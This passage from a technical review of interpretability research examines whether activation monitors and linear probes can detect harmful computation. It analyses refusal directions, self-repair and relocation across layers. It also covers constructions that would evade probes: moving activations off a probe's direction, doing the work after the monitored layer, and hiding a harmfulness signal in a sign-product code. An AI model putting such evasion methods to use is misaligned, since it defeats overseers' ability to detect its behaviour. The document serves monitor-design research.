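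Sample size alone could explain much of this. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts produce activations that vary along at most 199 dimensions around their mean. The method would then classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as inert, regardless of how later layers use them.

The method also measures where activations vary, while the null space depends on what the later layers respond to. Suppose the output is the first of two numbers plus ten times the second, and the second is always zero on ordinary text. The method would classify the second number as inert because it never varies, yet changing it would have the larger effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimated subspace matches the null space of J.

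J also changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, so an alternative that works on every prompt must lie in the null spaces of all of them. If each prompt's Jacobian responded to 139 of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions, with no overlap between prompts, 15 prompts would leave no common null space. The argument therefore holds only if the Jacobians respond to largely the same dimensions across prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that they do, since the same weights process every prompt, but they assume this overlap in their illustration rather than measuring it.

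### Whether the tests reveal a null space

In the main test, adding a random orthogonal vector to a steering vector hardly changed the traits of the output. A null space could explain this, but so could several other things.

One is the size of the added vector, which had a length of 1. Adding it at right angles to a steering vector of length 10 would turn that vector by less than 6° and lengthen it by 0.5%. Jacob G-W's vectors had lengths of 7 to 20 in another small Qwen model, so a vector of length 1 may well be a minor disturbance.

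A separate test is more informative because the added vector was as long as the steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the Euclidean distance that each vector moved the logits. If the added vector were in the null space, it would not move them at all. In Qwen, it moved them 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector did across the five traits. In Llama, it moved them 0.54 to 0.84 times as far.

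The paper emphasizes a different comparison. It divides the distance between the outputs for v and v + v⊥, where v⊥ is the added vector, by the distance between the outputs for v and for a random vector of the same length. The ratios were between 0.47 and 0.73, and the paper interprets values below 1 as evidence that orthogonal additions are less disruptive than random directions. But the distances between the vectors themselves are enough to produce a ratio below 1. Adding v⊥ moves v by one vector length, while replacing v with a random vector, which is almost orthogonal to v in so many dimensions, moves it by about √2 lengths. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is close to Qwen's values of 0.67 to 0.73.

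Llama's lower ratios have a similar explanation. Suppose v moves the logits by a distance b, a random vector moves them by a, and the two movements are at right angles. The two outputs are then √(a² + b²) apart. This prediction is within about 7% of the measured distance in nine of the ten cases and within 15% in the other, Llama's agreeableness. Four of the cases are in the table.

| Model and trait | Movement from v | Further movement from v⊥ | Measured distance between v and random | Predicted distance |
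|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |

The added vectors in this test therefore behave like any other random vectors and are far from the null space of J. Even an approximate null space would have to reduce the movement much more than this.

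Weak steering is another possible explanation for the small trait differences. If v hardly changed the text, v and v + v⊥ would look alike because neither had much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors reliably shifted the traits in the intended direction, so this cannot be the whole explanation. But the logit movements are modest when spread over the vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen2.5 and 128,000 in Llama 3.1. The typical movement per token is between 0.1 and 0.6. A rise of 0.1 in a token's logit increases its odds by about 10%, and a rise of 0.6 by about 80%. These are averages over all tokens, and a steering vector could move the few tokens that matter most for a trait much further.

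The equivalence was also weaker for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts, where the two versions differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, conventionally a medium to large effect. Most other differences were small, both on familiar prompts and on prompts with new topics and genres. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger differences to noisier trait classifiers. But random noise in a classifier would ordinarily make the standardized difference smaller, because it increases the standard deviation by which the difference is divided.

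The small trait differences have a simpler explanation that does not require J to have a null space. A trait score is a single number, so to first order only one of the d dimensions affects it, the direction of its gradient. A random vector is almost at right angles to that gradient, so it can change the logits a lot and the trait very little. Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar point by comparing the steering vector's effect to a steady wind and the added vector's effect to turbulence.

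These tests compared v with v + v⊥, both of which contain all of v. A monitoring probe that reads along v gives both the same score, because v·(v + v⊥) = v·v. The tests show that adding a large v⊥ can leave a trait unchanged, but not that the model can produce the trait without v.

The extra freedom helps an activation evade a probe only if the probe's direction differs from the one the later layers use. If the angle between them is φ and the probe has weights of length 1, lowering the probe's score by d without affecting the behavior requires moving the activation a distance of d / sin φ. In the toy model from the first section, sin φ was 0.8, so lowering the score by 2.4 required moving 3 units. At an angle of 30° it would require 4.8 units, and the distance grows without limit as the angle approaches zero.

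Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that could make it possible to recover a unique steering vector. These include statistically independent traits, a vector with few nonzero numbers, observations of the same trait in varied environments, and a known relationship between the vectors at successive layers. They did not test whether imposing these assumptions works in practice. It is hard to justify assuming few nonzero numbers in the residual stream, because a rotation can spread one number over thousands without changing the model's output. Consistency across layers seems more promising, since the orthogonal code vectors at layer 8 led to nearly the same direction at layer 16.

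### Refusal cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* applies a stricter test than either of these experiments. It requires every direction in a region to influence refusal. Adding more of each direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must affect refusal while leaving the model's responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

The regions are cones. Given N orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, the cone contains every combination

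λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Combining two perpendicular basis vectors with non-negative coefficients gives a quarter of a plane, and combining three gives one octant of a three-dimensional space. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction could cancel the effect of the others. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust the basis, testing both the basis vectors and random directions between them, and made the vectors perpendicular again after each step.

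The researchers then sampled 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though the weakest directions became less effective as they added dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was faster in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since activations have 1,536 numbers in the model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,120 in the one with 14 billion. But they note that there may be regions they did not find.

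Five is much smaller than 800 mainly because the criterion for a cone is stricter. A code vector only had to reproduce one layer-16 activation on one prompt, while every mixture of a cone's basis vectors must work with limited side effects. The sampled directions all had length 1, so mixing did not shorten them, whereas plain averaging did shorten the code vectors.

A five-dimensional cone is also easier to reconcile with a single true direction. The 1/c² bound allows five orthogonal vectors to each have a cosine of up to 1/√5, or 0.45, with the same direction, which is far above chance. If that direction lay in the middle of the cone, every mixture of the basis vectors would be closer to it than the basis vectors themselves. This would fit the paper's report that the basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, tend to lose their effect first. The cones alone therefore do not show that refusal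 has five separate mechanisms.

### Orthogonal directions that still interact

Researchers often take orthogonality as a sign that two directions operate independently. Within one layer, this is correct in a limited sense. Removing the component of an activation x along a unit vector v gives x − (v·x)v, and if r is orthogonal to v, this new activation has the same dot product with r as x did.

Even when two directions are at right angles, later layers can make one affect the other. Suppose the next block adds the first number of an activation to the second whenever the first is positive. It turns (3, 1) into (3, 4). If we set the first number to zero beforehand, the block receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged, so the second number ends up as 1 instead of 4.

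*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the same kind of interaction in real models. The researchers found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, which is the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. On 128 harmful instructions, they removed each direction in turn and tracked the other through all the layers. Removing either one reduced the other's presence in later layers.

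They therefore proposed a stronger criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer ℓ in the set,

cos(x(ℓ), λ) = cos(x̃(ℓ), λ)

where x(ℓ) is the ordinary activation and x̃(ℓ) is the activation when the researchers remove μ at that layer and at all earlier ones. The same must hold with λ and μ exchanged. In practice the search penalizes differences between the two sides, so it finds directions that satisfy the equation approximately. Exact equality would be hard to achieve, partly because removing a component shortens the activation and this alone changes its cosine with other directions.

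With this penalty, the researchers found a direction in the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model that barely interacted with the usual one. They then found several more, each approximately independent of all the earlier ones, though each tended to affect refusal less than the last. Removing several together had a cumulative effect, which is evidence that they do not all represent the same component. Changing the prompt could also alter how strongly activations extended along the first of these new directions, so it is not an artificial direction that ordinary inputs never reach.

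Two directions that are independent in this sense can still act through a shared third direction. For example, if a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers is high enough, neither number affects the other, but both affect refusal through the sum. The criterion would not detect this because it tracks only the two directions. A monitor that reads only the first number could then fail while one that reads the sum still works. The search also optimized all the directions for the same target responses, which the paper acknowledges may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

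### Different kinds of refusal with a shared core

Joad and colleagues looked for distinct directions by varying the reason for refusing. They assembled 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests the model cannot fulfill, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, they subtracted the average activation for 32 harmless prompts from the average for 32 prompts that call for refusal.

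The cosines between directions for different categories were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because directions estimated from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The categories formed two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities or unclear requests.

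The researchers compared steering along these directions on a test set with equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model refused and answered, so all refusal rates began at 50%. In Gemma 2, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see at these rates, since almost any effective vector will bring refusal close to 100%. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal on harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama 3 and left it at 50% in Qwen.

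The directions had clearer effects on the reason the model gave for refusing. In Gemma 2, steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human always produced refusals that cited the model's nature or abilities. Several safety directions always produced refusals that cited harm or ethics, and the direction for incomplete requests led the model to call the request unclear in 76% of cases. Llama 3's reasons were more mixed. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety, so that direction does not control every kind of refusal.

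To explain the similar refusal rates, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into candidate features. They ranked each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. A small set of features ranked near the top in many categories, while a larger set was specific to one or a few. Reconstructions from each category's top features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with that category's direction, so these few features capture most of the direction.

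The angles between the directions are consistent with a shared core. Suppose each direction has a cosine of a with the core, and the rest of it is orthogonal to both the core and the rest of every other direction. The cosine between any two directions is then a². A typical cosine of 0.5 between directions gives a ≈ 0.71, so directions that are 60° apart can each have a cosine of 0.71 with the same core. The 1/c² bound does not limit the number of such directions, because they are not orthogonal to each other.

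A probe along this common part would keep 71% of the signal from every category, compared with 50% for a probe along another category's direction. For the nearly orthogonal pairs, the shared part may be much smaller. Whether this approach would help monitor harmful computation depends on how much its different forms share. Shah and colleagues found that 55 harm directions lie within a very small subspace, which is encouraging, but those directions come from probes that recognize harm, and the directions a model uses to produce it could be arranged differently.

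## Other circuits and other layers that can do the same work

The last section covered different activations at a single layer. A model might also perform the same computation with different components, such as a later layer or other attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer). A monitor that reads particular components fails if the model can perform the computation without them. Most research on circuits doesn't directly test whether a computation can move between components. It counts the explanations that fit a network, and many explanations can fit a computation that hasn't moved.

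### 85 circuits among six hidden neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The inputs feed three neurons, which feed three more, which feed the output, for 18 connections in all.

The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit alone. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a low range that stands for 0 and a high range that stands for 1. A neuron's activations can often be divided in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut is at 0.3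 and an AND gate if it is at 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate mapping, they replaced the activations of those neurons with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would if the mapping were correct. Across the two algorithms they tried, 159 mappings passed this test every time, including some for each algorithm.

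In networks trained on logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several gates at once lowered the counts. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Most of these numbers are counts of different descriptions of the same computation. All the interpretations of a circuit refer to the same weights and activations, so calling a neuron an AND gate instead of an OR gate doesn't relocate any computation. The same is true of the 159 mappings. The 85 circuits are closer to relocation, because each one still works when the rest of the network is removed, but they overlap heavily. If each hidden layer had only one neuron, the output would be a monotonic function of a single weighted sum of the inputs (assuming a common activation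 function such as ReLU), and no such function computes XOR. A working circuit therefore needs at least three hidden neurons. The network has six, so at most two of the 85 circuits can have no hidden neurons in common.

### The same task in separately trained models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 small recurrent networks, trained separately, to see whether training can arrive at different mechanisms for one behavior. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update the same hidden units after each item. Each of these networks had six hidden units and tracked with 100% accuracy whether it had read an odd number of 1s. The researchers replaced the activations of some units with those from another sequence and measured how often the final output followed the replacement. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of units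 for which this happened more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two units, nineteen of three and one of four.

They ran the same test on six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. OpenAI's original model needed three heads. Five models that other researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds needed two each. At a stricter threshold of 95%, two of those five needed a third head. Their best pairs of heads had succeeded 90.5% and 90.7% of the time, barely enough to meet the lower threshold.

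The heads' layers matter more for monitoring than the number of heads. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so only their layers can be compared across models. In all five seed models, the pair had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, and the original model's three heads were in layers 7 and 8. Changing the seed therefore moved this work by a few layers at most, and a monitor that read the residual stream after layer 10 would come after these heads in all six models.

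In each seed model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient. This result applies to the intact model, so it does not rule out other heads taking over if that pair stopped working.

### What it costs to certify a claim about mechanism

The developer of a monitor would like to know, with a stated risk of error, that a particular set of components carries a behavior. He et al. worked out how many interventions such a claim requires. The number depends on the "information distance", their term for how different the real model looks, in the available experiments, from the most similar model for which the claim would be false.

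Suppose the claim is that replacing three heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The most similar model that falsifies the claim has a rate of exactly 90%. A single success or failure hardly distinguishes the two, but on average each trial adds a little evidence for the true rate. The average amount per trial is the KL divergence between the two rates:

D = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

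Keeping the probability of certifying a false claim below α requires at least ln(1/α)/D interventions on average. For α = 5%, this is about 293. The minimum rises to about 1,260 if the true rate is 92%, and to about 5,230 if it is 91%. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold therefore roughly quadruples the minimum number of interventions.

No number of trials can settle a claim if the available experiments would give the same results in some model for which the claim is false. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward one whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. Tests of inputs and outputs at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Likewise, if a computation relocates without changing the outputs, only internal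 measurements can reveal the move.

The researchers then audited seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on three simple tasks. Before each audit, they registered the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions, and the number was within the predicted range for 89% of them.

All 220 claims had the form "some set of at most k heads is sufficient", which a single example can prove. A claim that no smaller set is sufficient must exclude every smaller set, and excluding all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. The largest model in the audit has 784 heads, which form about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. A guarantee that harmful computation has no alternative route would likewise have to exclude every alternative. The certificates also apply only to the distribution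 of prompts that the interventions sampled, and an attacker can use prompts outside it.

### Later layers that compensate for a missing one

The residual stream lets one layer compensate for another. Its final activation is the sum of the initial activation and every block's output. Deleting one block's output leaves the earlier outputs unchanged, but every later block then receives a different input and may produce a different output. Researchers detect compensation by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a token's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when they remove the component and let all later ones respond. If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later components have made up part of the loss, which is called self-repair.

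Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, where some heads became active only after the main ones were disabled. They suspected a side effect of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 32-layer model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a general explanation. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on unrelated prompts, across 1,209 factual statements. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was disabled, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

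*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to a token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers. It was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

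Part of this compensation happens without another component taking over. Removing a head usually shortens the final activation, and the normalization that follows divides by its length. If the length falls by 2%, everything that remains grows by about 2%. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough indication. Some neurons also partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the score falls by only 0.3.

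Rushing and Nanda also discussed a speculative explanation in which computation does relocate. Several heads would be able to do the same job, and the first to do it would leave a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. If that head were removed, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job. In support, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 began copying names when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read. But the model did not seem to compensate at all for the loss of some types of head, such as those that continue a repeated sequence.

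### Backups or counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the backup heads respond when the main heads are removed. In intact GPT-2, the correct name scored 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held normalization fixed, so normalization does not explain the response.

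Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures the effect of removing each head, once with the main heads present and once with them gone, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, did not reveal the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

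The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. In twelve tests covering four types of head, the method's scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the measured repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything dormant wakes up. They studied four chat models that judged statements true or false, and in each found one or two neurons responsible for a little over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength λ of the true-or-false signal in them, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

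E(λ) = own + γλ

With own = 1 and a slope of γ = −3, for example, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, opposing the verdict. It contributes +1 when the signal is absent and +4 when the signal is reversed. A single test that deletes the signal would make the component look like a backup switching on, although it follows the same rule in all three cases. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2's name task, seven of ten heads fit the rule, all with negative slopes.

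The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied also responded gradually, contributing more with each main head removed. Both studies find that other components supply part of the answer once the usual ones fail. If the coupling is fixed in advance, however, a defender may be able to predict where compensation will occur. Ahmad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the strength of a coupling and how well the later component's input weights align with the key neuron's output weights. Anyone with the weights can calculate this alignment. Their evidence comes from single-token answers, and they leave longer generated text to future work.

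The effect of self-repair on a monitor depends on where the monitor reads. In the example from McGrath and colleagues, a monitor that read only the output of attention layer 18 would miss the contribution that moved to layer 20. A monitor on the residual stream after layer 20 might still detect it, because both layers raise the score of the same token and the final matrix that computes the score has not changed. In all of these experiments, the researchers disabled the original component themselves and did not test whether a prompt could shift the work to another layer.

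### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Changing the weights gives more freedom to relocate a computation than relying on existing backups. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model stores a fact is also the best place to change it. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001.

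They next used ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, the edits achieved an average of 99% of the maximum possible increase in the probability of the new answer. The average was above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

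Edits nearly always worked outside the last layer, so tracing results had little variation in success to explain. The high success rate is also evidence about relocation, because it shows that someone who can modify the weights can install a new answer at almost any depth, including layers where tracing finds little sign of the old one.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that truthfulness, like single facts, can be edited at many different places in a model. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, they used probes to choose the 16 where true and false answers were easiest to tell apart. Adding the average difference between true and false examples at these heads made the model more truthful, and doing so at random heads had much less effect. This didn't establish that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads, because when the researchers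 optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuned model, though probes had not scored highly on any of the five heads. Wang and Veitch conclude that finding where a probe reads a concept doesn't provide a way to monitor the behavior, because changes at unrelated locations can produce it.

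That conclusion holds for monitors that read only the chosen heads. But all heads write to the same residual stream, so edits at different heads could still produce similar activations in later layers, as the orthogonal code vectors did. Wang and Veitch did not report whether this happens.

Studies from 2026 complicate the general claim that location and editing are unrelated:

- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing itself is unstable. It placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.
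- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, LLaDA, the correlation across layers between tracing and editing success was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits at layers chosen by tracing with edits at the last three layers. The two were almost equally reliable, at 95.2 and 94.8 out of 100, but on a finer test of generalization the last three layers scored 70.9 and the traced layers 75.0.

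The last result suggests that an answer to one prompt is easier to relocate than an ability that has to generalize. If so, an attacker who wants a fixed response to a secret trigger has more layers to choose from than one who wants the model to solve new harmful problems.

### The limit set by depth

A computation with several dependent steps cannot start arbitrarily late, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each step needs the result of the previous one, and a layer can do only one such step, then k steps need k layers. Méloux and colleagues used the same restriction when they listed algorithms for XOR. They assumed that each neuron acts as at most one gate, so a network of depth d can implement only formulas nested up to d levels deep. For a depth of three, that left 56 ways to write XOR.

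In a model with L layers, the first of k steps can happen no later than layer L − k + 1. By the end of layer m, only L − m layers remain, so the model must already have finished at least k − (L − m) steps. For a model with 32 layers this gives:

| Dependent steps | Latest layer for the first step | Steps finished by the end of layer 16 | Steps finished by the end of layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 0 or more | 0 or more |
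| 10 | 23 | 0 or more | 2 or more |
| 20 | 13 | 4 or more | 12 or more |
| 30 | 3 | 14 or more | 22 or more |

A ten-step computation can therefore take place entirely after a monitor at layer 16, while a twenty-step one must produce at least four intermediate results by that layer. The monitor may still fail to recognize them, since the early steps of a harmful task may look like ordinary processing of the prompt. The number of possible layers for each step also falls as the computation gets longer, from 23 with ten steps to three with thirty.

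These figures are approximate because a real layer may not perform exactly one step. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP, and together they could do two dependent steps, which would double the available depth. The relevant k is the number of dependent steps in the shortest method the model can learn, which may be much shorter than the method a person would use. For example, adding 16 numbers one at a time takes 15 dependent steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes four.

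Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because each token the model writes enters the first layer at the next position and passes through all 32 layers again. A computation of 100 dependent steps is too long for one pass but could fit into four passes. If the model writes down the result of every step, each pass has to do only one step, and depth no longer forces any step to happen before layer 16.

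The extra depth comes from the written token, not from the extra position. In the equations that McGrath and colleagues give for a transformer, attention at layer ℓ reads activations from layer ℓ − 1 at the current and earlier positions. A result that exists only in layer 20 at one position is therefore available to later positions only from layer 21 onwards, with 12 layers left. To feed the result back in at layer 1, the model has to write it as text, where a text monitor can look for it. The written token is also in the residual stream from the first layer of the next pass, before any activation monitor reads it. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so the model has to spread a long intermediate result over many tokens.

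## Nonlinear encodings that a linear probe misses

A computation can stay at the same layer and still go undetected by a linear probe if the model stores its result in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover. Unlike a rotation, which defeats only a fixed probe, this kind of encoding also defeats a linear probe that has been refitted.

### A concept hidden in a product

Let m be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Let s be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of m. The model stores the pair (s, s·m) instead of m.

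| | s = 1 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (m = 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Harmless (m = −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Each coordinate alone is equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever m is. Both classes average to (0, 0), so a linear probe cannot separate them by their means. With weights w₁ and w₂, and ignoring the shared offset, the two harmful examples score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the two harmless ones score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Both sets of scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights. The product of the coordinates s and sm is s²m = m, so a probe with one product term has an AUC of 1.

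A linear probe with an AUC of 0.5 can still detect some harmful requests. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only at (1, 1), so this probe would catch half of the harmful requests without a false alarm. Ordinary training would not find it, because the standard loss for a linear classifier is lowest for this encoding when both weights are zero. But a defender who suspected the encoding could set the weights by hand. Hiding m in the product of five signs instead of two lowers the best possible accuracy of a linear probe only from 75% to 69%.

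The code requires an extra coordinate and a sign, s, that is balanced and unrelated to the concept. If s were 1 in 60% of cases, the second coordinate alone would have an AUC of 0.60.

The model also needs a nonlinear step before it can use m. One way to recover m uses the identity

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2m

An MLP block can compute each absolute value with two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. m is then a weighted sum of four neurons, so a linear probe on the neurons can read it. If the block writes m to the residual stream, a linear probe can read it there too. To keep m hidden there, the model has to decode it, use it and disguise the result within one block, and do the same in every later block that needs it. The disguise has to end at the last layer, where each token's score is a weighted sum of the activation's components.

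A defender who adds one product term to a probe may still miss the code. Rotating the code by 45° puts the harmful examples on the first axis, at (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), and the harmless ones on the second. The product of the coordinates is then zero for all four examples, so the probe needs the difference of the squared coordinates instead. The probes that Lee and Kondor restricted to a few products failed for the same reason.

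### Nonlinear codes that networks learn unprompted

The sign product is a made-up example, and the problem matters only if networks learn something like it. The clearest case of a learned code that linear probes miss comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. The networks with 512 or more units stored the token at each position in its own linear subspace. Swapping these subspaces between two sequences changed the output as expected in 91% to 100% of cases. Such swaps never worked in the two smallest networks, although these networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly.

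The small networks used one direction for each token and marked the token's position in the sequence by the magnitude along that direction. Similarly, the number 3.57 holds the digits 3, 5 and 7 at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and isolating the 7 requires first subtracting 3 and 0.5. The network outputs the token with the largest magnitude, receives it back as input, subtracts it, and continues with the next largest. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced single tokens by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled for the position. The networks then repeated the altered sequence in 83% to 87% of cases.

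Lack of space probably explains the code by size. Giving each combination of 30 possible tokens and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, far more than the 64 dimensions of the second-smallest network, whereas the code by size needs only 30. In that network, a linear probe and a nonlinear probe trained to predict the whole sequence at once both failed, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded. A nonlinear probe can therefore miss a nonlinear code if the probe's form doesn't match the code's.

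Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this code suits only information that the network reads back in order, and that they did not test transformers. They suspect that language models face a similar pressure, because these models represent very many features in a relatively small residual stream.

The examples found in language models are milder. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, but a linear probe can still recover much of the information in it. With seven days evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe pointing at Monday scores Monday at 1, Sunday and Tuesday at 0.62, and every other day lower, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A linear probe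 can separate any run of neighboring days from the rest, but not a set like Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Later work gives more reason to doubt that the circle is an unusual encoding. The 2024 paper had found that the circle also tracks time continuously, with earlier hours shifting a day towards the previous one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B by moving activations at an early layer around a curve fitted through the seven days. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Mentioning an hour turned the activation towards a neighboring day by at most 6.3°, whereas neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it about as much. Moving an activation along the curve had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while moving it along a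 direction outside the plane of the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The hour lies mostly along a separate direction, at 88° to the plane of the circle, where a linear probe could find it. So far, researchers have found features that need several dimensions in language models, but they have found encodings that a linear probe misses entirely only in much smaller networks.

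### A suppressed feature that only a flexible probe finds

Samanta and colleagues' network, which compresses sixteen features into four numbers, shows how a nonlinear code can arise when features have to share dimensions. In their main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis. If we ignore the other features and the offsets, the network's position on that axis is h = B − A. The output for B can then be ReLU(h) and the output for A can be ReLU(−h), so one number can encode both features as long as they rarely occur together. When they do occur together, information is lost, because A at 0.3 without B gives the same h as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

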